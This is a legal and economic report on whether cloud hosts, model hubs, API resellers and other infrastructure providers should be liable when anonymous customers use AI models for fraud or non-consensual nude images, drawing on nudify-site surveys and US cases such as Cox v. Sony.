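# Secondary liability of cloud hosts, model hubs and API resellers for harmful uses of AI

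## Who stands between an AI model and an anonymous user?

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else committed, such as an employer's liability for a crash its driver caused. Lawyers and legislators are now asking whether companies that host, distribute or resell AI models should also be liable when a customer uses a model to defraud someone, break into a computer or make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The question is most pressing when nobody can find the customer.

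A model often passes through several companies before it reaches a user. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in this supply chain into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users, though one company may play several of these roles. The paper links this arrangement to the "many hands" problem, an older worry that when many parties contribute to a computer system, each can pass the blame along. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a more detailed map for a single harm, AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent, and includes 11 kinds of technology, from training datasets to payment processors.

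This report uses "infrastructure provider" broadly, to mean any company that supplies something a deployment needs (computing, storage, delivery, model access, payment) without running the deployment itself. Seven kinds of company matter most, and they differ widely in what they can stop. In the table, an API is the connection through which one company's software sends requests to a model on another company's servers.

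| Company | What it supplies | Can it switch a harmful deployment off? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained model, either closed (it stays on the developer's servers) or open-weight (anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights) | Closed model: yes, by cancelling the account. Open-weight model: no, once someone has a copy |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | A site where users upload and download models, and sometimes run them on the site's own machines | It can delete the listing and stop anything on its own machines. Copies already downloaded keep working |
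| Cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services | Rented servers and AI chips on which customers run their own software | Yes, for whatever runs on its machines. The operator can start again elsewhere |
| API reseller | Access to a closed model, which it buys from the developer and sells on, alone or inside an app | Yes, for its own customers |
| Content delivery network, such as Cloudflare | Fast delivery of a site's pages from servers near the visitor, usually with protection against attacks | It cannot stop the model. It can leave the site slow, exposed or unreachable until the operator finds a replacement |
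| App store | Discovery and installation of phone apps, often with payment | It can remove the app. A website that offers the same service stays up |
| Payment processor | A way to charge customers | No, but it can cut off the money |

Even a "yes" in the last column may mean less than it appears to, because the same model can be available in several places. Ding and colleagues recount that X restricted its Grok chatbot to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, after a wave of sexualized images, but free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app.

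Companies also dispute where they belong in the chain. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reported on research by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan into 88 sites that publish non-consensual intimate images. Cloudflare supplied the largest share of services to those sites, and WordPress supplied most of the software that manages their pages. A WordPress spokesperson objected that WordPress is open-source software and that its makers cannot access or control sites hosted by others. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a related business, does host millions of sites. Both have a point, because the WordPress name covers both the software and a hosting business, and only the hosting business runs servers that it can turn off.

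### Whose wrong, and whose liability

The direct wrongdoer is the person who commits the underlying wrong, such as the fraudster, the operator of a nudify service (a site or app that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes), or the customer who uploads the photograph. Victims and prosecutors would normally go after that person, and sometimes they can. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026) reports that the total had reached 22.

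Secondary liability gives an injured person someone else to sue, and it comes in two main forms. Contributory liability falls on a party that helped or encouraged the wrong with a required state of mind, typically some kind of knowledge. Its counterpart in the general law of civil wrongs is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help. Vicarious liability rests on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, whom the defendant had the right and ability to control. Copyright law also requires the defendant to have drawn a direct financial benefit from the wrong. A safe harbor shields a provider from liability, often on the condition that the provider removes material after receiving notice of it.

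These one-line versions are looser than the tests courts apply, but they show why the type of provider matters. A cloud host can cut off a customer, which looks like control, but it may not know what the customer's software does. A reseller that reads its customers' requests may know far more but be less involved in running the machines.

### Four kinds of anonymity

In the mildest kind of anonymity, the victim can't identify the person responsible, but a provider may be able to. Public registration records did not show who owned 144 of the 181 nudify websites in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies online harms. But a company sold each of those domains, and it may have the buyer's name, card number or at least email address on file. The obstacle is getting the company to disclose what it has.

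The problem is worse when the customer's identity record is false. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, argues that more work is needed to tie cloud accounts reliably to particular people and firms. It warns that AI may make this harder, citing websites that claimed to generate photographs of highly plausible fake IDs. It proposes thoroughly verifying a small group of customers, mostly large corporations working on the most advanced models. That group would not include someone renting a few chips to run an image generator. Invented identities are fairly common in advertising for nudify services. Patane's report for the network-analysis company Graphika, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes Facebook pages that bought nudify ads using AI-generated or stock profile pictures and two- or three-part personal names.

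A user can also hide behind a reseller. The developer of a closed model then knows who the reseller is, but not who is using the model. Requests from thousands of people may arrive through a single account. Whether anyone can trace a request to a person depends on what the reseller asked for at sign-up and whether it kept records. Payments to nudify sites can also pass through intermediaries. On one site with more than a million estimated visitors a month, ISD found "dealers" whom the operators had recruited through a public Google form. The dealers accept customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App and pass it on, so the payment company sees only one private person paying another.

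Finally, there may be no provider involved when a user generates harmful content. ISD traced a routine on the message board 4chan and in technical forums on Reddit in which people follow a step-by-step guide, download an open-weight model and the software to run it, make the images on their own computers and post them through anonymous websites. They don't need an account with any company to generate the images. A hub supplied the model, perhaps months earlier, and probably supplied the same file to a great many people who did nothing wrong with it.

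Operators also combine these methods, and a company name on the site does not always make the operator easier to identify. The company behind one of the busiest nudify sites is registered in Belize and in England, where one of its addresses is a home in Norwich. Estonian law governs its customer contract, and one entity collects customers' money while another provides the service. ISD managed to identify 14 corporate entities behind the sites it surveyed, and none had all its registrations in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership.

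### Three cases

Three cases cover most of the ground, and the differences between them matter for every liability rule that anyone has proposed.

In case A, an operator downloads an open-weight image model from a hub, rents servers from a cloud host under a false name, and runs a nudify service on them for paying customers. The operator also needs a domain name, a way to collect payment, and probably a content delivery network. Many companies could interfere with this business, but none of them knows who the operator is. The case is realistic in that, according to ISD, operators typically build nudify tools on general-purpose image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which anyone can download. But it is partly a reconstruction, because nudify sites do not disclose which model they run, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced particular services to particular models.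 A victim who sued the hub in case A would have to prove such a link.

In case B, which is hypothetical, a fraudster opens an account with a reseller and uses a closed model to write messages that trick people out of their savings. The model never leaves the developer's servers, so the reseller and the developer could each stop the fraudster's access at any moment. Both also handle the fraudster's requests, whereas the cloud host in case A may never look at the requests there. But they lack context, since a message that asks a customer to confirm a payment reads much the same whether a bank or a thief ordered it.

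In case C, a person runs downloaded weights at home, makes fake nudes of a colleague and posts them. There is no operator, rented server or payment. Only the hub or developer, for making the weights available, or the site that hosts the images could be secondarily liable.

### What researchers found behind nudify sites

Most of the available figures concern services like the one in case A. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis published a study in Indicator, a publication about digital deception, of how 85 nudify websites made money, marketed themselves and stayed online. They reviewed each site by hand and drew further data from several outside services. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85. Visitors could log in to 53 of the sites with an ordinary Google account, using Google's sign-in button. Some sites also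 took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

Indicator estimated that the whole business might be worth up to $36 million a year, although Ding and colleagues cite this upper limit as "over" $36 million. The sum is tiny beside the revenue of Amazon or Google, which would hardly notice losing such customers. If these companies keep serving them, it is more likely because they do not know about them or do not check than because they want the money.

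Traffic is harder to measure. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, an earlier and smaller count, estimated that 31 sites had a combined 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported that ten leading sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months. Five of those ten used Cloudflare and six offered Google sign-in.

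The 2026 survey by ISD is the broadest so far. Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked by hand that each site offered to make sexualized images from uploaded photographs. They found 181 sites, which together had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest had more than 9 million. The researchers then used an automated scan of public technical records to identify the companies serving these sites. Cloudflare provided delivery and attack protection for 104 sites, and 28 used Vercel, a company that hosts the visible part of websites. Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains.

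These figures do not reliably show growth, because visits and unique visitors are different measures, the ISD survey's traffic numbers are modelled estimates, and the samples differ. ISD's ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, a monthly rate roughly five times that of Indicator's ten. Some of that difference may be growth, but ISD also counted face-swap and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, and many visitors to those tools have no interest in nudes.

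The evidence of concentration looks more solid. Two companies served about 73 percent of the sites in each study (Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025, Cloudflare and Vercel in 2026), though the exact match is surely a coincidence. There are also fewer operators than sites. When ISD examined 28 of the busier sites closely, matching site icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups of domains under common control. ISD concludes that action by a few providers could disrupt a large part of the trade, but adds that operators can move their sites quickly because they run on standard web software. It does not suggest that the providers know about these customers, which would be a major part of the case under any rule that makes liability depend on knowledge.

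Source code and public network records show which company delivers a site's pages, but not whose chips run the model, and an operator can easily buy the two services from different companies. The figures therefore provide a lot of information about Cloudflare as a delivery network, but little about which cloud hosts generate the images.

Payment data needs the same caution, because a company's name or logo on a page does not prove that the site is its customer. ISD's scan found the names of Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. In the closer look at 28 sites, "pay by card" often led to an intermediary that took the card payment and paid the operator in cryptocurrency. A card company that wanted to drop nudify merchants might therefore find none among its customers.

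None of this carries over easily to case B. Researchers can find nudify services because those services have to advertise. A fraudster who writes messages in a reseller's app has no website, domain or checkout page, so a survey built on search results would miss him.

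## Why hold a provider liable for what its customer did?

Economists usually defend secondary liability as a way to prevent harm rather than to punish the provider, an argument that predates the debate over AI. Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, asked whether a firm that makes photocopiers should compensate authors for unauthorized copies, and whether computer makers or internet access firms should be liable for music piracy. A photocopier maker cannot control how a machine is used after selling it, just as a developer cannot control an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. But an internet access firm can disconnect a customer at any time, as can a cloud host or an API reseller.

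### When suing the wrongdoer deters nobody

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) begins with two conditions that together make secondary liability unnecessary. First, the wrongdoer must be within reach of the law, meaning that a victim can identify him and he has enough money to pay. Second, he must be able to bargain easily with whoever else might have prevented the harm. For example, if a retailer's delivery driver can pay for any accident, it makes little difference which of the two is liable, because they will settle the matter in the employment contract. The driver will ask for higher wages to carry the risk, or the retailer will agree to cover him. They will also agree to inspect the van every morning if that is worth the trouble.

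This no longer holds if the driver cannot pay. The retailer can leave the liability with him, and then neither of them has much reason to do the inspection. Much the same happens if witnesses saw the company's name on the van but not who was driving. Lichtman and Posner say that both situations in effect cap what the pair will have to pay.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how liability affects people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose someone can spend x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would cost the victim L. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. But a person whose assets y are less than L cannot lose more than y. If he is strictly liable (liable however careful he was) and indifferent to risk, he will minimize x + p(x)y instead, and so spend too little on care. In Shavell's example, he has $30,000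 and might cause $100,000 of harm. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is then worth $1,000 to society but only $300 to him, so he will skip it if it costs $500. He will also be too willing to take up the risky activity. Insurance may not help, because seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to the victim.

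Shavell was writing about accidents, whereas a fraudster or the operator of a nudify service does harm on purpose. The cap on liability still applies, because a plaintiff cannot recover more than the wrongdoer has.

Anonymity is a separate problem. Economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes to distinguish people whom nobody can find from people who cannot pay. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for anonymity, higher damages, does not work when the wrongdoer is poor. If victims catch a wrongdoer only one time in ten, courts can in theory restore deterrence by awarding ten times the harm when he is caught. For $100,000 of harm, the award would be $1 million. A wrongdoer with only $30,000 cannot pay more than that, so his expected penalty is a tenth of it, or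 $3,000. Prison might provide the missing deterrence, but Lichtman and Posner doubt it, because the chance of arrest is small, juries are reluctant to impose long sentences for non-violent crimes, and keeping people in prison is expensive.

### What a gatekeeper has to be able to do

If the wrongdoer is out of reach, the next candidate is somebody who could have stopped him. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied Kraakman's framework to the internet and lists his four conditions, which in plainer words are:

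1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that is practical to impose deters it.
2. The gatekeeper does not have enough reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

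An anonymous nudify operator fits the first half of the list. Penalties hardly affect him, and a host that ignores him suffers none of the harm. Stopping him reliably is much harder. Kraakman (1998) observes in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongs depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs a respectable accountant, and the supply is limited. Somebody who wants to rent a few AI chips for a month has far more choice and gains nothing from the seller's reputation.

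How hard it is to detect misuse depends on what kind of gatekeeper the law requires. Zittrain explains that Kraakman's "bouncers" turn away people who fail a simple test, while "chaperones" have a long, close relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A cloud host that asks for identity documents is a bouncer, while an API reseller that reads its customers' requests looks more like a chaperone. But Zittrain was skeptical that the operators of early online message boards could act as chaperones for defamation, since they would have had to judge whether each message was true. The reseller in case B has a similar difficulty with a message that could come from a bank or a thief.

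Lichtman and Posner add two considerations, control and activity level. Control is the ability to detect or deter the wrong. Activity level is the idea that liability can be useful even when the provider can do nothing more to prevent harm. If a retailer must pay for unavoidable delivery accidents, for example, deliveries will cost more and there will be fewer. Lichtman and Posner would not make internet providers liable on this ground alone, partly because a new subscriber also brings benefits that the provider cannot charge for, such as purchases from online shops or contributions to free software. A cloud host's lawful customers also bring such benefits.

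This leaves little support for holding a model hub liable in case C, where a person runs downloaded weights at home. The hub no longer controls the file, and reducing the supply of models would mostly hurt people who do nothing wrong with them. The argument for liability is stronger if the hub could have seen the problem before the download, for example because the uploader's description advertised the model for undressing people. Zittrain expected regulators who could no longer rely on intermediaries to turn to software authors, and perhaps to require programs that can be recalled or modified after users obtain them, which is not possible with an ordinary file of model weights.

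A provider may be a poor target for liability even if it has plenty of control. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by watching calling patterns, yet Lichtman and Posner would probably not make it liable, because the monitoring would reduce privacy and disrupt many legitimate calls. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing more efficiently than the alternatives would. That depends on many conditions that are hard to establish, and nobody seems to have established them for AI hosts.

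### No one to sue and no one to bill

Anonymity strengthens the case for secondary liability because the victim may otherwise get no compensation. Perry and Zarsky describe the American case *Zeran v. America Online*, in which the court held that a message board operator was not liable for an anonymous user's defamatory posts, even after it learned of them. Liability could also reduce anonymity, since a provider that has to pay whenever it cannot name the culprit has a good reason to find out who its customers are. Lichtman and Posner want internet providers to help identify the people who release malicious code.

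But anonymity also removes much of what makes secondary liability work in employment, where economists have studied it most. An employer can train a driver, watch him and dismiss him. In his survey, Kraakman compares the threat of dismissal to a gatekeeper's power to withhold its services. A host can close an anonymous customer's account, but the customer may need only a new email address to open another. In the standard account, a company that pays for a wrong can also pass some of the cost back by contract to the person who committed it, but a host can't do this when its contract is with a false name.

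The host therefore has to protect itself before any harm occurs. It can turn customers away, monitor them, charge everyone more, or take a deposit. Lichtman and Posner suggest something like a deposit for email, with each sender posting a small bond that he forfeits if the message carries a virus. A deposit restores some hold over a customer whom nobody can identify, but it is hard to make it large enough. A $1,000 deposit would keep out many students and small firms, and it would cover only 0.2 percent of a $500,000 fraud.

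Monitoring customers also carries a risk for the host. A firm that monitors for misconduct will prevent some of it, but it also collects evidence that others can use against the firm, a perverse effect that Jennifer Arlen identified in 1994 and Kraakman's survey describes. If a host is liable only for what it knows, its lawyers may sensibly advise it not to look. Lichtman and Posner think courts should be suspicious of any company that has used contracts or its choice of technology to keep itself ignorant.

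### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers only to show which quantities matter. A cloud host has 10,000 customers, ten of whom will each do $500,000 of damage. The host could run a $20 check on each customer. The checks would stop 60 percent of the harm, but they would also wrongly reject 100 lawful customers who each value the service at $5,000.

| | None of the stopped harm moves elsewhere | 80% of it moves to another host |
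|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of the checks | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Loss to rejected lawful customers | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Net result | Gain of $2.3 million | Loss of $0.1 million |

The check breaks even when about 77 percent of the stopped harm moves elsewhere. A share that high is at least conceivable in case A, because ISD observed that nudify operators can move their sites quickly.

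The table somewhat understates the value of the check because it assumes that rejected lawful customers never find another host. If 80 percent of them do, their loss falls to $100,000 and the check yields a net gain of $300,000, even though most of the harm has moved elsewhere. The check's value therefore depends a good deal on who can more easily start again with another host. An experienced operator with several false identities may well do so faster than a student whose passport the software failed to read.

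A liable host's expected liability falls by $3 million whether its check prevents the harm or moves it to a competitor, so the host will run the check even when doing so leaves society worse off. Putting the same liability on every host would help, because the operator would then face a similar check at the next one, but he could still look for a host abroad. Extending liability to other companies in the supply chain would also duplicate work. If five companies serving the same 10,000 customers each ran a $20 check on every customer, the checks would cost $1 million in total, even though each harm can be prevented only once.

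### Why a liable provider turns away too many people

In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using Napster, a music-sharing service, over the university's network. Yale immediately blocked Napster. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, uses the case to explain why a provider will tend to be too strict. Yale faced the lawsuit, but the students got most of the benefit from traffic on the network, so Yale lost very little by blocking Napster.

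His worked example concerns a website that displays photographs, each worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright, which does 1,000 of harm and carries an equal penalty. The owner can use either of two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. The careful filter removes half of the infringing photographs and no legal ones. The aggressive filter removes 60 percent of the infringing photographs but also a tenth of the legal ones.

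| | Owner runs the site and is liable: net value per photograph | Outside host is liable: cost to the host per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Careful filter | **120** | 70 |
| Aggressive filter | 110 | **60** |

An owner who is liable for her own site chooses the careful filter, which is also best for society. But a host that collects a fixed fee loses nothing when a filter removes a legal photograph, so it chooses the aggressive filter. Making the host pay for exactly the harm done is therefore not enough to make it behave well.

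The same thing happens to the invented cloud host. Suppose it earns $200 from each customer and must pay for all the harm they do. A customer with a 0.04 percent chance of being harmful costs it $200 on average (0.0004 × $500,000), so it will refuse anyone riskier than that. But each lawful customer is worth $5,000 to society, so the host should refuse only customers whose risk is above 1 percent (0.01 × $500,000). A customer with a 0.5 percent risk would bring society about twice as much benefit as expected harm, yet the host will turn them away. Even the average customer is too risky for the host, because ten in 10,000 customers, or 0.1 percent, are harmful. A host that could not tell its customers apart would lose an average of $300 on each and would have to raise its prices or close.

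Lichtman and Posner more or less recommend raising prices. They reply to Hamdani that sellers in any competitive market make little on the last sale, and nobody treats this as a reason to relax the rules. Restaurants bring business to their neighbors, yet cities do not suspend the health code to keep them open. If internet access does more good than subscribers will pay for, they think the government should subsidize it instead of reducing providers' liability. They add that viruses also drive people offline.

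If the host can price risk accurately, they are right.

 

With the invented numbers, the customer whose risk is half a percent would pay an extra $2,500 for a service worth $5,000 to him, so he would stay. Only customers whose risk is above roughly 1 percent would leave, and society should refuse them anyway. But a host seldom knows an individual customer's risk, and a higher price does not deter a fraudster with a stolen card. If the host instead adds the same surcharge to every bill, lawful customers pay for the harmful ones, and customers who get little value from the service leave first.

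Hamdani doubts that paying a provider to be less strict would work well, because customers cannot easily see how strict it is. Microsoft's Hotmail, for example, blocked outgoing messages to certain sites for months before users learned that this was deliberate. A provider could advertise its leniency, but that would attract wrongdoers and look bad in court.

How far a provider's interests diverge from its customers' depends on how it earns money. Hamdani contrasts universities, which give students free internet access, with auction sites, which take a share of each sale and so lose income when they remove a lawful item. By that reasoning, an API reseller that charges for each request should be somewhat less quick to block lawful uses than a hub that offers free downloads. Hamdani thinks strict liability with reduced penalties could work for auction sites. In other settings he looks to other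 remedies, including a negligence rule, under which a court sets the required level of monitoring and a provider that meets it is not liable.

Shavell's model gives another reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a person who takes proper care is not liable, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive to take care, and Shavell shows that some people will take proper care under it even though they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. This matters for small resellers, which may themselves be judgment-proof. But neither rule will make a reseller careful if it has almost nothing to lose.

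### Paying for someone else's choice

Another objection is that liability is unfair to the provider, because the customer, not the provider, chose to do the harm. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), on the moral responsibility of accountants, lawyers and bankers, points out that such firms exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. This argument is even stronger for a company that rents out servers, since it may know far less about its customers than an accountant does. The company may also eventually pass the cost on to its customers. Spread over the 10,000 customers in the invented example, the $5 million of harm comes to $500 each, and nearly all of those customers did nothing wrong.

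Lichtman and Posner answer that the law routinely holds one party liable for what another did. Bars can be liable for drunk drivers, landlords for crimes against their tenants, and car owners for the people who borrow their cars. Several of these examples support their argument less than they seem to, because the defendant is liable partly for its own carelessness. The landlord is liable for taking inadequate precautions, and the North Dakota statute they cite for bars covers customers who are under 21 or obviously drunk. The fairness objection is much weaker when a host ignored a specific and credible warning than when it had no way to know.

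Whether victims can protect themselves also matters, because holding one party liable can make others less careful. Lichtman and Posner worry that internet users would neglect their own virus protection if providers had to pay for every infection. That concern applies to case B, where banks and their customers can do much to prevent fraud. It hardly applies to fake nudes, because making one takes only an ordinary photograph, and few people can keep every picture of themselves from a colleague.

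## What must be proved against a provider in the United States?

In the United States, copyright law, trademark law and general tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as fraud and invasion of privacy) have separate tests for when a provider is liable for what its customer did. One fake nude can support several claims. The victim can sue for invasion of privacy and, if the image was made from a selfie, probably for copyright infringement too, because the person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright. Even a plaintiff who proves every element of a claim may lose, because a safe harbor such as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act can block it.

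### Copyright before 2026

The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, so judges developed the rules. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) begins with a 1911 Supreme Court case about a 15-minute film of *Ben-Hur*, made without a license from the book's publisher. The makers sold the film to dealers and advertised it for public showing, and the Court held them liable for the infringement that theaters committed by screening it. The Court added that a seller who merely knows or suspects what a buyer intends to do is not usually an accomplice.

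In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its customers copied television programs. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a program to watch later was such a use. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, testified that they did not object to the practice.

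Sony had no further dealings with customers after the sale, but an online service continues to deal with its users. For services, lower courts relied on a test from a 1971 appeals court decision, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and induced, caused or "materially contributed" to it. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned this into something close to a notice rule, under which the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take simple measures to stop the damage, and did not. Under that rule, a victim who sent a cloud host the address of the nudify site in case A, along with her selfie, would have had a reasonable claim.

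*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) added a second route to liability. Grokster and a rival distributed file-sharing software that could carry lawful files but mostly carried pirated music, and they had no control over the software once people had it. The Supreme Court held that they could still be liable because the evidence showed that they wanted people to infringe. They had sought out former Napster users, had built no filter, and earned more advertising revenue as use of the software grew. The Court cautioned that the missing filter would not have been enough by itself.

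### What *Cox* changed

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired MarkMonitor to detect people sharing their songs and identify those people's IP addresses. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and considered closing an account after 13 notices. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands of subscribers who had not paid their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement it was told about.

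A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the Fourth Circuit threw out the damages but upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringers.

All nine justices voted to reverse in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on March 25. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that contributory liability requires proof that the provider meant its customers to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this in only two ways:

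1. The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as Grokster did.
2. The provider's service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is therefore not enough to make a provider liable. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* reports that the record companies soon dropped similar suits against Verizon and Altice and would no longer argue the merits against Grande Communications, another internet provider, from which they had once won $46.8 million. News publishers also dropped their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement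 claim* (2026).

*Cox* binds every American court that hears a contributory copyright claim, and its wording does not limit it to companies that sell internet access. The National Law Review notes that the holding refers to service providers generally, and mentions cloud platforms, web hosts and content delivery networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make suits against AI companies over their users' infringement harder to win.

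The cloud host in case A now looks safe from this claim, even if it received a hundred notices about the nudify site. Its servers run all kinds of lawful software, and renting them out on ordinary terms does not encourage anyone to infringe. A host that advertised its willingness to ignore complaints would be in more danger. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case decided later in 2026, the Supreme Court accepted that encouragement can be implicit if it is clear and affirmative, though vague language is not enough.

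A hub that offers a general-purpose image model is in much the same position as the maker of the Betamax video recorder. A small add-on model that does nothing except undress people in photographs is a harder case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes an early ruling in which a court examined particular scripts in an NVIDIA toolkit instead of the whole toolkit, so a plaintiff might persuade a court to examine one listing instead of the entire hub. The test would still be whether the add-on has uses that do not infringe copyright. A man who runs it on a photograph he took of a colleague does not infringe copyright, because he owns the copyright in the photograph. An add-on that is good for little besides abuse could therefore still pass the test.

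Copyright is seldom a concern for the reseller in case B, because most scam messages do not copy anyone's work and a model that writes emails has many lawful uses.

Some lower courts may resist *Cox*. Six days after the decision, a federal court in California allowed a photographer's company to proceed with a suit against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court reasoned that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Ochoa calls the legal grounds for such distinctions tenuous, which seems right because the Supreme Court treated inaction as insufficient and did not make Cox's warnings a condition of its rule. But Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, predicts that judges will keep finding ways around the decision by limiting it to its facts, stretching inducement, or relying more on other kinds of liability. Hosts may also store infringing material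 on their own machines, which exposes them to claims of direct infringement, for which neither knowledge nor intent is necessary. Ochoa therefore expects them to keep removing material after notice.

### Control and profit

A provider is vicariously liable for copyright infringement if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and benefits financially from it directly, whether or not it knew of the infringement. *Cox* did not change these rules, because the Supreme Court declined to hear the vicarious liability part of the case.

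According to Ochoa, most courts accept the power to cut a customer off as enough control, and on that view the host, the hub and the reseller all have it. The deciding question is usually whether the provider profited from the infringement. The jury had found against Cox on this claim too, but the Fourth Circuit reversed because subscribers paid the same flat monthly fee whether or not they infringed. The record companies pointed out that file-sharing made up 13 percent of Cox's traffic and that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more for data. The judges answered that people also buy fast connections for films and video games, and that there was no evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted anyone to Cox. They ruled this way even though Cox had kept some infringing customers because they paid well, including one whose bill was $317 a month, according to *Internet Access Providers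 Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers’ Infringements* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Cloud hosts and resellers often charge by use, so they cannot make the flat-fee argument in the same form. A nudify operator who makes twice as many images may need twice as much computing time. But he would pay the same rate to make harmless images, and the host would probably argue that it profits from selling computing time, whatever the customer uses it for. This argument is weaker if the host knows that almost everything one customer does is infringing. A hub that gives models away charges no such fee, though it may sell advertising, and Ochoa thinks some courts will treat advertising revenue as a sufficient financial benefit.

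Outside copyright, vicarious liability normally requires a relationship such as employment, in which one party acts on the other's behalf. The fraudster in case B does not act on the reseller's behalf, so his victims could not hold the reseller vicariously liable.

### Knowingly helping with a tort

Victims in cases A and B would mostly sue under state tort law, where *Cox* is only an analogy. One possible claim against a provider is aiding and abetting. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a person is liable for this if they know that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and give that person substantial assistance or encouragement.

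The Supreme Court examined the idea at length in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The relatives alleged that the companies knew this and did too little about it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had given ISIS no special treatment and their ordinary services were too remote from the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the Court also said a defendant must help with a specific wrongful act, and that general support for an enterprise is not enough.

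*Taamneh* interpreted a federal antiterrorism statute, so state courts do not have to follow it in a case about fraud or fake nudes. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also described the ruling as narrow. But state courts are likely to find the Court's reasoning useful, because it drew heavily on the common law, which they also apply.

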